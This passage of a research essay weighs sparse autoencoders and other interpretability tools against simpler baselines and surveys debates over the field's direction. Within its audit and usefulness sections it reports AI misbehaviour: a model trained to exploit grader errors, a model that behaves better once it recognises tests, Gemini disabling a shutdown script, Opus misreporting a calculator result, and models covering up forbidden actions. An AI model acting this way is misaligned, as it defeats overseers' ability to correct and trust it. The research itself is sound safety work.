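The comparison has limits. Patching can reveal more than removing single parts, and an engineered chip may be a poor guide to a trained network. Transformers compiled from short programs are a closer match. A researcher can label what each part does without looking at the program, then count how many labels conflict with it.

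## How to check whether a description is useful

People want descriptions of a network's internals for practical reasons, such as catching harmful requests, changing how a model behaves or finding out why it did something strange. Even an accurate description may be no help with these tasks if a simpler method works as well, so researchers have to test a method that uses the description against the simpler one.

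### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a company wants to flag requests for help with phishing, and a researcher has found a latent labelled "phishing". A fair test of whether the latent helps has five steps:

1. State the task without the framework's vocabulary. "Flag requests for help with phishing" qualifies. "Find the phishing latent" does not, because only a dictionary can do that.
2. Choose the strongest cheap rivals. Here they include a keyword search, a prompt asking a language model to judge the request, a linear probe and a fine-tuned classifier. If the question is why a model did something, the obvious rival is to read the reasoning it wrote down.
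3. Give each method the same labelled examples and about the same effort in tuning.
4. Test on unfamiliar data, such as requests in another language or requests disguised as fiction.
5. Count the full cost, including training the dictionary, labelling its latents and the time people spend on it.

The measure of success also has to fit the task. As with the vague "numbers" label, a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples understates the problem of false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are about phishing. One detector catches 95 of them and raises 10,000 false alarms, while another catches 90 and raises 1,000. Most companies would prefer the second, but the first would score higher on the balanced test.

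Costs can also change the verdict. Suppose a dictionary costs $200,000 to train and label, plus $50 to check a latent for each new concept, while a probe costs $500 per concept, mostly for labelled examples. The dictionary is cheaper only if someone needs more than about 440 concepts. If another group has already published a dictionary for the same model, using it is cheaper from the first concept, provided its latents are accurate enough.

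### Detecting and steering known concepts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of this kind, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. The team had expected a classifier built from a few readable latents to handle unfamiliar data better, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

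Classifiers built on the dictionary's latents did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the activations, which was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used the single best latent could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary on conversations closed only about half of this gap.

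In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, because a poor result on one task might have been due to chance. They also tested harder conditions that might favour SAEs, with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels or a change in the data between training and testing. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from a set of standard classifiers and then from the same set with SAE probes added. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the results. This is a good design for testing any new tool, because it measures what the tool adds for someone who already has the others.

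*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering of 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that lacks it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

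| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Difference in means is about the simplest way to find a direction. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Prompting, which is just asking the model to include the concept, steered far better than any of the directions in the table, and fine-tuning came second.

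The SAE scored poorly at detection because the automatic labels pointed to the wrong latents. When the researchers chose a latent using labelled examples instead, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.92, so most dictionaries did contain a reasonable detector for the concept. But anyone with labelled examples could also train a probe. Counting words did almost as well, which suggests that the detection task was fairly easy. The probe's results again show that a direction can detect a concept well without producing it well, since its direction was about as good as any at detection but the worst in the table at producing the concept.

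The failure of SAE steering in *AxBench* came partly from how researchers picked latents. A later paper, *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that push the output towards it. Keeping only latents with a strong effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods trained on labelled data.

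The same idea works without a dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models based on the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

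That last result agrees with the 2025 comparisons. Neurons need no further training, so they are attractive when there are no labelled examples or no time to collect them. When examples are available, training a classifier is usually better. For steering, even a method that matches the trained ones still has to outperform prompting.

### Finding what nobody specified

A probe requires someone to name the concept first and collect examples of it, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. In their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use this difference to reconcile the negative results on SAEs with the cases in which SAEs had helped. Nearly all of those cases involved finding something that researchers had not known to look for.

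The main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that suggests what distinguishes one group of texts from another, such as headlines that people click on from headlines they ignore. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects latents that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe what each one responds to. Researchers then test the descriptions on new texts. On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives, and it used a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods that rely on language models alone. Because the descriptions are tested on new texts, the result doesn't depend on whether the latents are real units of the embedding model.

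Nanda makes the same distinction in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses he had not expected, but did worse than steering vectors and linear probes when he already knew the concept. A project on hallucination, for example, unexpectedly found latents that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

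Claims that a method helps people make discoveries also need to be tested against rival methods. Kantamneni and colleagues at first thought that SAEs were helping them find mislabelled datasets and misleading correlations, then got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE. A discovery is also easier to reproduce once someone knows what to look for, so the comparison is fairest when the people using the rival method don't know what was found.

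Audits of deployed models provide some of the best cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to turn the model's activations into sentences, which repeatedly described the user's first language as really being Russian. In one transcript, these descriptions began before vodka came up in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, references to that language appeared well before the switch, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

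This pattern suggested that someone had translated prompts into English for the training data and left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. A short script comparing the language of each prompt and its answer could have found them too, but nobody had a reason to write one. The tool provided the hypothesis, which the researchers then confirmed in the training data without relying on the tool.

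In another case from the same audit, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result, though its response could look like deception. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's output. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active in the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its precomputed answer than to the calculator's.

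Case studies like these show that a tool can help, but not how often it does or how many false leads an auditor follows first. Audits of models with a planted fault measure this better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the known errors of the systems that grade models' answers, then challenged four teams to discover its hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. Because the successful teams had several advantages at once, the result does not show how much SAEs contributed.

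Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the same model. Agents with natural language autoencoders found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than agents with the baseline tools, sometimes without the training data. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than the autoencoders' scores on questions about a text, such as guessing a user's occupation, because, as the researchers point out, a language model that simply read the text would probably do well on those questions.

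An auditor who uses the descriptions to flag problems also has to account for the number of tokens sampled. In the tests for awareness of being evaluated, a transcript counted as aware if the description at any one of 50 random tokens indicated awareness. If the descriptions wrongly indicated awareness at only 0.5% of tokens, and these errors were independent, 22% of transcripts without awareness would still count as aware.

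Neurons have also been useful in similar tests on planted behaviours. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They also examined "unlearning", which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Looking inside the model changed the practical conclusion, because someone who looked only at its falling test scores would have concluded that the unlearning had worked.

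### When one vector or no internals are enough

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

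The success is hard to verify because steering can make a model misbehave by damaging it, so some of the 8% might not be behaviour that the model would show outside tests. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much misbehaviour steering causes by itself. It is also not enough that the model stops mentioning tests, because several directions achieved that without changing how the model behaved.

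Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without access to its internals. Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This answered their question, so they investigated no further.

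### Should usefulness decide what researchers study?

Nanda and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should measure progress on a proxy task, an objective test that can be run today in place of a goal that can't yet be tested directly. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to stop a current model from doing so. They recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail. They think exploring out of curiosity is fine, but they aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to a result on some task.

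Their main evidence is their own experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, and say they learned little about whether dictionaries were useful until they tried them on tasks. They also doubt that anyone will fully reverse engineer a large model soon, because dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, backup components obscure the effects of interventions, and current models act through long sequences of steps and tool calls. They still call ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several", but want to judge it by its results on tasks.

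Proponents of proxy tasks acknowledge that these tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every careful liar. Proxy tasks can also go beyond narrow engineering targets to include discovering a hidden objective or predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. Proponents ask only that the evidence make sense to someone who does not already accept the framework. "Steering with this direction increases blackmail" meets that standard, but "this latent matters causally and its top examples look like tests" does not.

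Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to a debugger, which shows a programmer what the code is doing, and compares the pragmatic methods to inserting print statements and guessing. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might for an honest model and a scheming one. He also argues that researchers doing ambitious work can measure their progress by whether circuits become simpler while remaining faithful. His group trains small transformers in which most weights are zero, which makes their circuits much smaller. Nanda and colleagues see no sign that work of this kind will become efficient enough for the largest models.

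Another objection came from Richard Ngo, who argued in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. One reply was that most progress is incremental, so people who think incremental work can reduce the risks from AI should generally prefer it. Newton and Darwin are also examples selected for their success, so they don't show how many scientists followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

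In an older online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant suggested a compromise something like industrial policy, in which funders support a promising method before it can compete but still hold the final comparison. That comparison is demanding for ambitious work because, as with loss recovered, an explanation can score highly and still describe a much weaker model. By the dialogue's rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance might leave out everything that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5. Another participant replied that the two models might differ mainly at a few crucial points, in which case explaining those points well would be enough.

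The participants also proposed a task that measures understanding directly. A researcher explains how a large model does something that a small model does badly, builds the explanation into the small model, and checks whether that model then gets 80% of the way to the large model's performance. An explanation that only sounds right would not improve the small model's performance.

Much of the disagreement is about whether measures such as faithfulness and reconstruction error are reliable guides. The evidence so far favours caution, since a circuit's faithfulness changes with the ablation used to measure it, and a wrong dictionary can have lower reconstruction error than a correct one. But basic research has produced useful tools faster than its critics might expect. The J-lens came from a study of whether Claude has something like a global workspace, and later the same year Shone and Dunlap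 used it to choose neurons for detection and audits.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the best-known advocate of understanding models completely by splitting them into readable parts. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that models don't express and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research, at several levels of description, on how models think and generalise.

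Lindsey gives these reasons:

- Safety work already needs interpretability, both to explain misbehaviour and to catch it during training and deployment.
- Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
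- Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.
- Alignment training often generalises poorly, and the team wants to understand why.

These reasons are about what safety work needs now, so the old programme could be right about how networks are built but too slow. The update is therefore weak evidence against any particular framework, and stronger evidence about which results Anthropic expects to need soon.

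Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier for partly different reasons. Disappointment with reverse engineering played a larger part, and the team had been impressed by how much it could learn from written reasoning in the Gemini shutdown case. If newer models reveal less in their reasoning, reading it will become less useful compared with using a description of the model's internals. A description that was less useful than written reasoning in 2025 may be more useful on a 2027 model, so researchers should repeat the comparison before relying on the old result.

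### What a win or a loss proves

A false description can be useful. The sentences that led researchers to Opus 4.6's faulty training data came from a method that often gets details of the text wrong. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries with a model that put the Earth at the centre. A researcher can test whether a description's content helps by giving some auditors the real labels and others the same labels shuffled among the units. If both groups do equally well, the benefit came from something else, perhaps from spending longer with the transcripts.

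A true description can also be less useful than a linear probe. Suppose a request is harmful only if it mentions weapons and also asks for instructions, and a dictionary has a correct latent for each property. Used alone, the weapons latent also flags history essays, and the instructions latent also flags requests for recipes. A linear probe can add the two directions and set a threshold that only requests with both properties reach, so it detects harmful requests better than either latent.

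Researchers can identify the kind of loss by training the same probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. If the probe does as well as it did on the original activations, the dictionary has kept the information, and the fault lies in using too few latents or the wrong ones. A worse result means the dictionary has lost something the task needs. DeepMind's team ran this test for harmful intent, and the probe trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the team's dictionaries had discarded relevant information. That is a fault in those dictionaries whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true.

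## When to keep, restrict or abandon a framework

After a result like DeepMind's, in which dictionaries performed worse than a linear probe, researchers still have to decide what to give up. They could drop the claim that the framework's units exist in the network, stop using the tool for some or all purposes, or stop treating the framework as the default research programme, the one that newcomers learn first and that gets most of the staff and money.

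Each decision depends on different evidence. If a dictionary performs worse than a probe at detection, that counts against using dictionaries for detection, but the dictionary's description of the model may still be true. When different training runs produce different latents, that is evidence against the claim that latents are the model's own units, though an unstable latent can still suggest a good hypothesis. A framework can also pass its tests but be too narrow to organise a field around. For example, there is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to count characters, but this describes only one small skill.

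### Is the field in a crisis?

People who discuss the default programme often borrow terms from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025) divides his account of how a field develops into four phases. A young field has no shared framework. Later, most of its members accept a paradigm, a common set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a solved problem. Anomalies are results that the paradigm should explain but can't. If they accumulate and remain unresolved, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis, which may end with a new paradigm.

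An anomaly can also last a long time without causing a crisis. Physicists still disagree about what happens when someone measures a quantum system. As *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) points out, the problem rarely disrupts their everyday work, so the paradigm survives.

In 2025 Lee Sharkey, who works on parameter decomposition, applied Kuhn's scheme to mechanistic interpretability. He argued that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from earlier research that modelled the mind with neural networks. He sees two smaller paradigms, or waves, within it. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for readable structure in neurons, until polysemantic neurons caused a crisis. The second began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition, and researchers turned to dictionary learning. Sharkey thinks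 that DeepMind's negative results turned existing discontent into a second crisis in 2025. He tentatively suggests that parameter decomposition might lead to a third wave.

One critic objected that parameter decomposition looks like the second wave with weights instead of activations, and Sharkey agreed that it keeps most of the second wave's ideas. Later events also fit the scheme badly, because several groups returned to neurons, the units of the first wave, in 2025 and 2026. Some of the evidence against neurons had come from measuring them in the wrong place. Researchers should check their measurements before counting an anomaly against a framework.

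Others say that the field has no paradigm yet, or no good one. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) quotes Kuhn's remark that the period before a paradigm has "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution". This description fits mechanistic interpretability, where researchers use "feature" in at least five senses and score the same circuit in incompatible ways. Sharkey grants that whether the field has a paradigm depends on whether one sees it as a branch of neuroscience or of machine learning. He also doubts that the answer affects what researchers should do.

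Chris Potts objects to the talk of crisis. He compares interpretability with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers there carried on and made progress after reports that some supposed breakthroughs came from test questions leaking into the training data. Potts thinks the more serious mistake was the earlier enthusiasm. For most of a year from May 2024, many people treated sparse autoencoders as the whole of interpretability without much evidence that they beat the alternatives. Opinion then reversed just as abruptly when prominent supporters turned critical. Spreading effort over several methods would have made sense throughout.

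A crisis in Kuhn's sense is a loss of confidence among researchers. They can have too much or too little confidence in a framework, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether latents exist or whether a dictionary will help with an audit.

### Do the repairs predict anything new?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test that depends less on the mood of researchers in a field. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members protect and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The hard core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune. They also proposed a planet to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

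A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and observations confirm some of them. It is degenerating if its members mostly patch it after each failure. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) explains that Lakatos did not think a failed experiment was enough to refute a theory. He called a theory falsified only when a replacement had more confirmed content.

For sparse autoencoders, the hard core is the claim that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. The form of the sparsity penalty, the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents belong to the protective belt. Researchers have changed all three, with varying results.

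| Repair | New prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the k largest activations | Little beyond removing shrinkage, which it does by design | Shrinkage disappears |
| Train a larger dictionary whenever something is unexplained | None, unless the researcher says when growth should stop | Cannot fail |
| Blame some splitting on too few active latents | General latents recover when more latents can be active | Confirmed in a text-embedding model |
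| Choose the number of active latents that minimises their overlap | Latents detect concepts best at that number | Confirmed in Gemma-2-2b |
| Penalise overlap and use a five-step encoder | Separate training runs agree | Confirmed on artificial data, failed on Pythia 160M |

The programme is still progressive by this test, but only modestly. The two confirmed predictions concern how to train a dictionary, and neither shows that a large language model computes with the latents.

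Researchers can also easily call a result a prediction once they know it. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a procedure that makes this harder. Researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then test it blind on models they have not used. They then intervene, with controls, and check whether the claim holds on unfamiliar inputs. For example, someone with a new kind of autoencoder could state in advance how much it should increase agreement between training runs on a named model.

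### What makes one explanation better than another

Lakatos judged whole programmes. For single explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from four traditions in the philosophy of science and give most of them a formula. For choosing between valid explanations, they put most weight on three:

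- Simplicity, which can mean few entities, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the explanation gives to data collected after someone proposed it.
- Being hard to vary, which means that small edits make the explanation worse.

To measure the last one, they use

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. Suppose the label "coffee" fails on passages about coffins. Adding "and coffins" might make the label 10 bits longer and improve the fit by 4 bits, so the score falls by 6 and the edit is an ad hoc patch. Changing the label to "words beginning with 'coff'" might cost 2 bits and improve the fit by 15. The score then rises by 13, so the original label was easy to vary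 and the researcher should replace it.

Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for linking findings:

CoEx(E) = log [P(x₁, x₂, …|E) / (P(x₁|E) · P(x₂|E) · …)]

For example, suppose that each of two findings has a probability of 50% under an explanation. If the findings were independent, the probability of both would be 25%. If the explanation attributes both to the same attention heads, the probability of both might be 40%, a gain of about 0.7 bits.

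Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that dictionaries are testable but too easy to vary. Some latents improve the reconstruction but hardly affect the model's output, so they act as free parameters, and researchers often enlarge dictionaries without a clear reason. Measuring simplicity by description length instead of the number of active latents helps make dictionaries harder to vary. Circuits do well on accuracy and testability but poorly on co-explanation, because researchers usually study each circuit alone and have no general laws about which circuits to expect. They compare cataloguing latents to naming beetle species without learning how beetles evolved.

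The method they rate most highly, compact proofs, turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. A better explanation allows a higher guaranteed minimum or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for large models this way.

The formulas are most useful for finding what an explanation lacks. They are less decisive than they look, because a label such as "negation" doesn't assign probabilities to data until someone adds a model of how the latent should behave, and the virtues can conflict with no rule for weighing them.

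### Profiles and grades

Barez and colleagues propose five tests, which they call dimensions, and want researchers to report results on all of them. Under their protocol, researchers first fix the behaviour and the criteria for success, then choose baselines such as random directions and single neurons. They also vary the seeds and settings, and report failures along with successes.

The output is a profile, and turning it into a decision requires thresholds, which Barez and colleagues admit may have no theoretical basis. The metrics also depend on choices within each test. For example, they define the specificity of a set of components S for a behaviour B as

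specificity = |s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|

where s is the effect of an intervention and the sum covers B and a set of control behaviours. Suppose disabling a circuit lowers the target score by 6 points and each control score by 1. With two controls the specificity is 6/8, or 75%, and with twelve it is 6/18, or 33%, although the circuit is the same.

The website Mechanistic Validity grades individual claims without numerical scores. *Verdicts* defines its five grades, and *Case Studies* applies them to 13 published claims.

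| Grade | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement | Most sparse autoencoder latents |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more than removing random parts of the same size | The indirect object circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient and specific to the behaviour | The greater-than circuit |
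| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| Validated within scope | The function of every part is known, and a new quantitative prediction has succeeded | Modular addition in a toy transformer |

Two other verdicts are not on this scale. A claim is underdetermined if competing explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and disconfirmed if one of its predictions fails or the effect turns out to be an artefact of the measurement.

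The weakest kind of evidence determines a claim's grade. If a latent has large causal effects but unreliable measurements, the claim stays at "proposed", whereas its profile under the five dimensions has one bad mark. The strict grading rule suits someone who has to rely on the claim in a safety case, while a profile is more useful for comparing methods because it shows what each does well.

The grades involve judgement too. *Verdicts* lists the greater-than circuit as mechanistically supported, while *Case Studies* puts it one grade lower. The circuit also failed all three of the statistical tests that Shi and colleagues ran. For latents, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* stresses that a low grade means evidence is missing, not that latents have been shown to be unreal. According to *Case Study*, the most serious gaps concern whether another method or training run finds the same latents,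 and whether a different label would fit equally well.

### Does the record justify abandoning the programme?

Grading individual claims doesn't settle whether the research programme behind them deserves its resources. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability should get far fewer resources. They object to its bottom-up approach, which tries to explain the whole model starting from neurons and circuits.

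Their argument is partly theoretical. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and a model that takes up terabytes probably has no explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Any short explanation will also omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The rest of their case is historical. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, images optimised to activate neurons and labels for BERT's neurons. They also cite researchers at DeepMind who spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task. The components those researchers found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns "roughly nonexistent". They would scale the programme down without ending it, and they favour representation engineering.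 This approach looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison.

The objection that explanations would be too long to read applies only to complete explanations of a model. An account of one behaviour can be short even if the model is huge, and software can search a description that is too long for a person to read. The objection that explanations miss rare cases is stronger, because published circuits often match a model on average but fail on individual prompts.

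The historical list combines different kinds of methods. Saliency maps, for example, score parts of the input, so their failures are weak evidence about methods that study neurons or circuits. Some useful results also came after the article appeared, such as the audit that traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected use of Russian to faulty training data. A record compiled from weaker models could not include some kinds of work. Nanda points out that researchers could not study how models behave when they notice a test until models were capable enough to notice one.

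But Nanda also says that near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to that research. Most of the practical successes since 2025 used directions, written descriptions or comparisons between models, and none needed a full account of the network. These successes are good evidence that looking inside models is useful, but much weaker evidence for working upwards from the smallest parts.

The two approaches also overlap. In a comment on the article, a reader described a small Llama model in which 13 of 15 latents had almost no effect when removed one at a time. The latents that tended to be active together formed five groups, three of which had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single latent. This is one informal report, but it shows how a bottom-up tool can lead to the larger patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

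The record therefore supports no longer treating the bottom-up programme as the default approach, a change that has largely happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes researchers giving up hope of one true technique, and the field becoming exciting again but harder to follow. The record does not support ending bottom-up work, since it produced some successful tools.

### Attention weights: a claim that researchers narrowed

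An older dispute, over attention weights, shows how a framework can remain useful even if its main claim is rejected. Attention weights are the proportions in which a model combines information from different words. In the 2010s, many papers presented them as explanations of a model's predictions, on the assumption that the most heavily weighted words mattered most.

The debate was mostly about text classifiers simpler than transformers, with a single attention layer. Such a classifier computes

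s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …

and predicts from s, where hᵢ is the vector for word i and αᵢ is its weight. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changes when one word is left out. They often found no correlation. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often succeeded.

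For example, suppose a film review contains "brilliant" and "moving", and each of these words has the single number 3 as its vector, while every other word has 0. With weights of 0.8 on "brilliant", 0.1 on "moving" and 0.1 spread over the rest, the weighted sum s is 2.7. Swapping the first two weights leaves s and the prediction unchanged, but a reader who relied on the weights would now name "moving" instead of "brilliant" as the reason for the prediction.

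Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test was unfair because it searched for new attention weights separately for each input and kept the rest of the model fixed, although training adjusts both together. They instead trained a second model to make the same predictions with different attention. They also argued that attention can be one of several explanations. In the film review, for example, both words are good reasons for a positive prediction.

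Their stricter test did not support the original claim. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, they could train such rival models, so attention is not always faithful. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later failed to produce rivals for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. That suggests the problem depends on the task, though a failed search doesn't prove that no rival exists. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) had already concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a safe guide to it.

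Newer experiments support that position. *ICE* (2026) scores how well attention picks out important words, with about 50% being no better than chance. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Qwen model scored 77% whether the researchers deleted the chosen words or replaced them with retrieved text. In a Llama model on the same task, it scored 86% with deletion but 43% with replacement, so the apparent success depended on how the researchers removed the words.

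Researchers gave up the general claim that attention weights rank words by importance, though the weights themselves are real quantities that the model computes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats a sensible-looking attention pattern as a plausible explanation and requires an intervention before calling it faithful. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention as a partial explanation of legal predictions, but checks whether the predictions change when the top-ranked sentences are removed. Wang and colleagues used attention patterns to guess what heads in GPT-2 did, then tested the guesses by patching.

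Better alternatives to attention weights helped settle the matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* recommends that people who want to know which words mattered use saliency methods, which researchers designed for that purpose. Details are still disputed, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the causal role of attention weights contested.

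### Sparse autoencoders: a decision still open

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the current urge to drop sparse autoencoders an overcorrection. Whether that is right depends on four conditions.

Failures limited to some uses of a framework justify restricting it only in those uses. Dictionaries have mostly performed worse than simple methods on known concepts, but have done better at suggesting unknown ones. The evidence against the existence claim is broader, because many latents do not recur across training runs, and latents from random networks can get equally good labels. But the latents that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction, so the failure is less severe for them.

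For some purposes, other methods work better than dictionaries. Probes and prompting take fewer resources for known concepts, and neurons give circuits of similar size without a second network. But neurons can't replace directions in the residual stream. Natural language autoencoders can describe an activation there, though they often get details wrong. Researchers have tried full parameter decomposition only on fairly small models. Nobody has yet replaced dictionaries as a way to list directions in the residual stream of a large model, so by Lakatos's standard nothing has falsified the programme.

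The repairs have led to some confirmed predictions, which is enough to justify further research by a few groups. But different training runs on language models still give inconsistent results, and until the repairs fix this, more funding for larger dictionaries would be hard to defend.

The cost of adopting dictionaries depends on whether they already exist for a team's model. Public dictionaries for Gemma 2 are free, so trying them costs little. Potts estimates that training that collection again would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing, not counting the cost of running the model and storing its activations. A team with a new model should therefore start with neurons, probes and prompts, and train a dictionary only if it can't answer its question with these.

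| What is at stake | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that a whole dictionary lists the model's own units | Give it up | Dictionaries for a large model that agree across seeds and sizes and clearly beat random networks |
| The claim that a particular latent is real | Judge it case by case | Tests of recurrence, rival labels and interventions on that latent |
| Detecting or steering known concepts | Use simpler methods | A consistent advantage over probes and prompting on new tasks |
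| Finding unknown concepts | Keep the tool, and confirm its suggestions on other data | A rival that finds as much for less |
| Default research programme | Give it up, but keep some research going | Several new predictions confirmed on large models |

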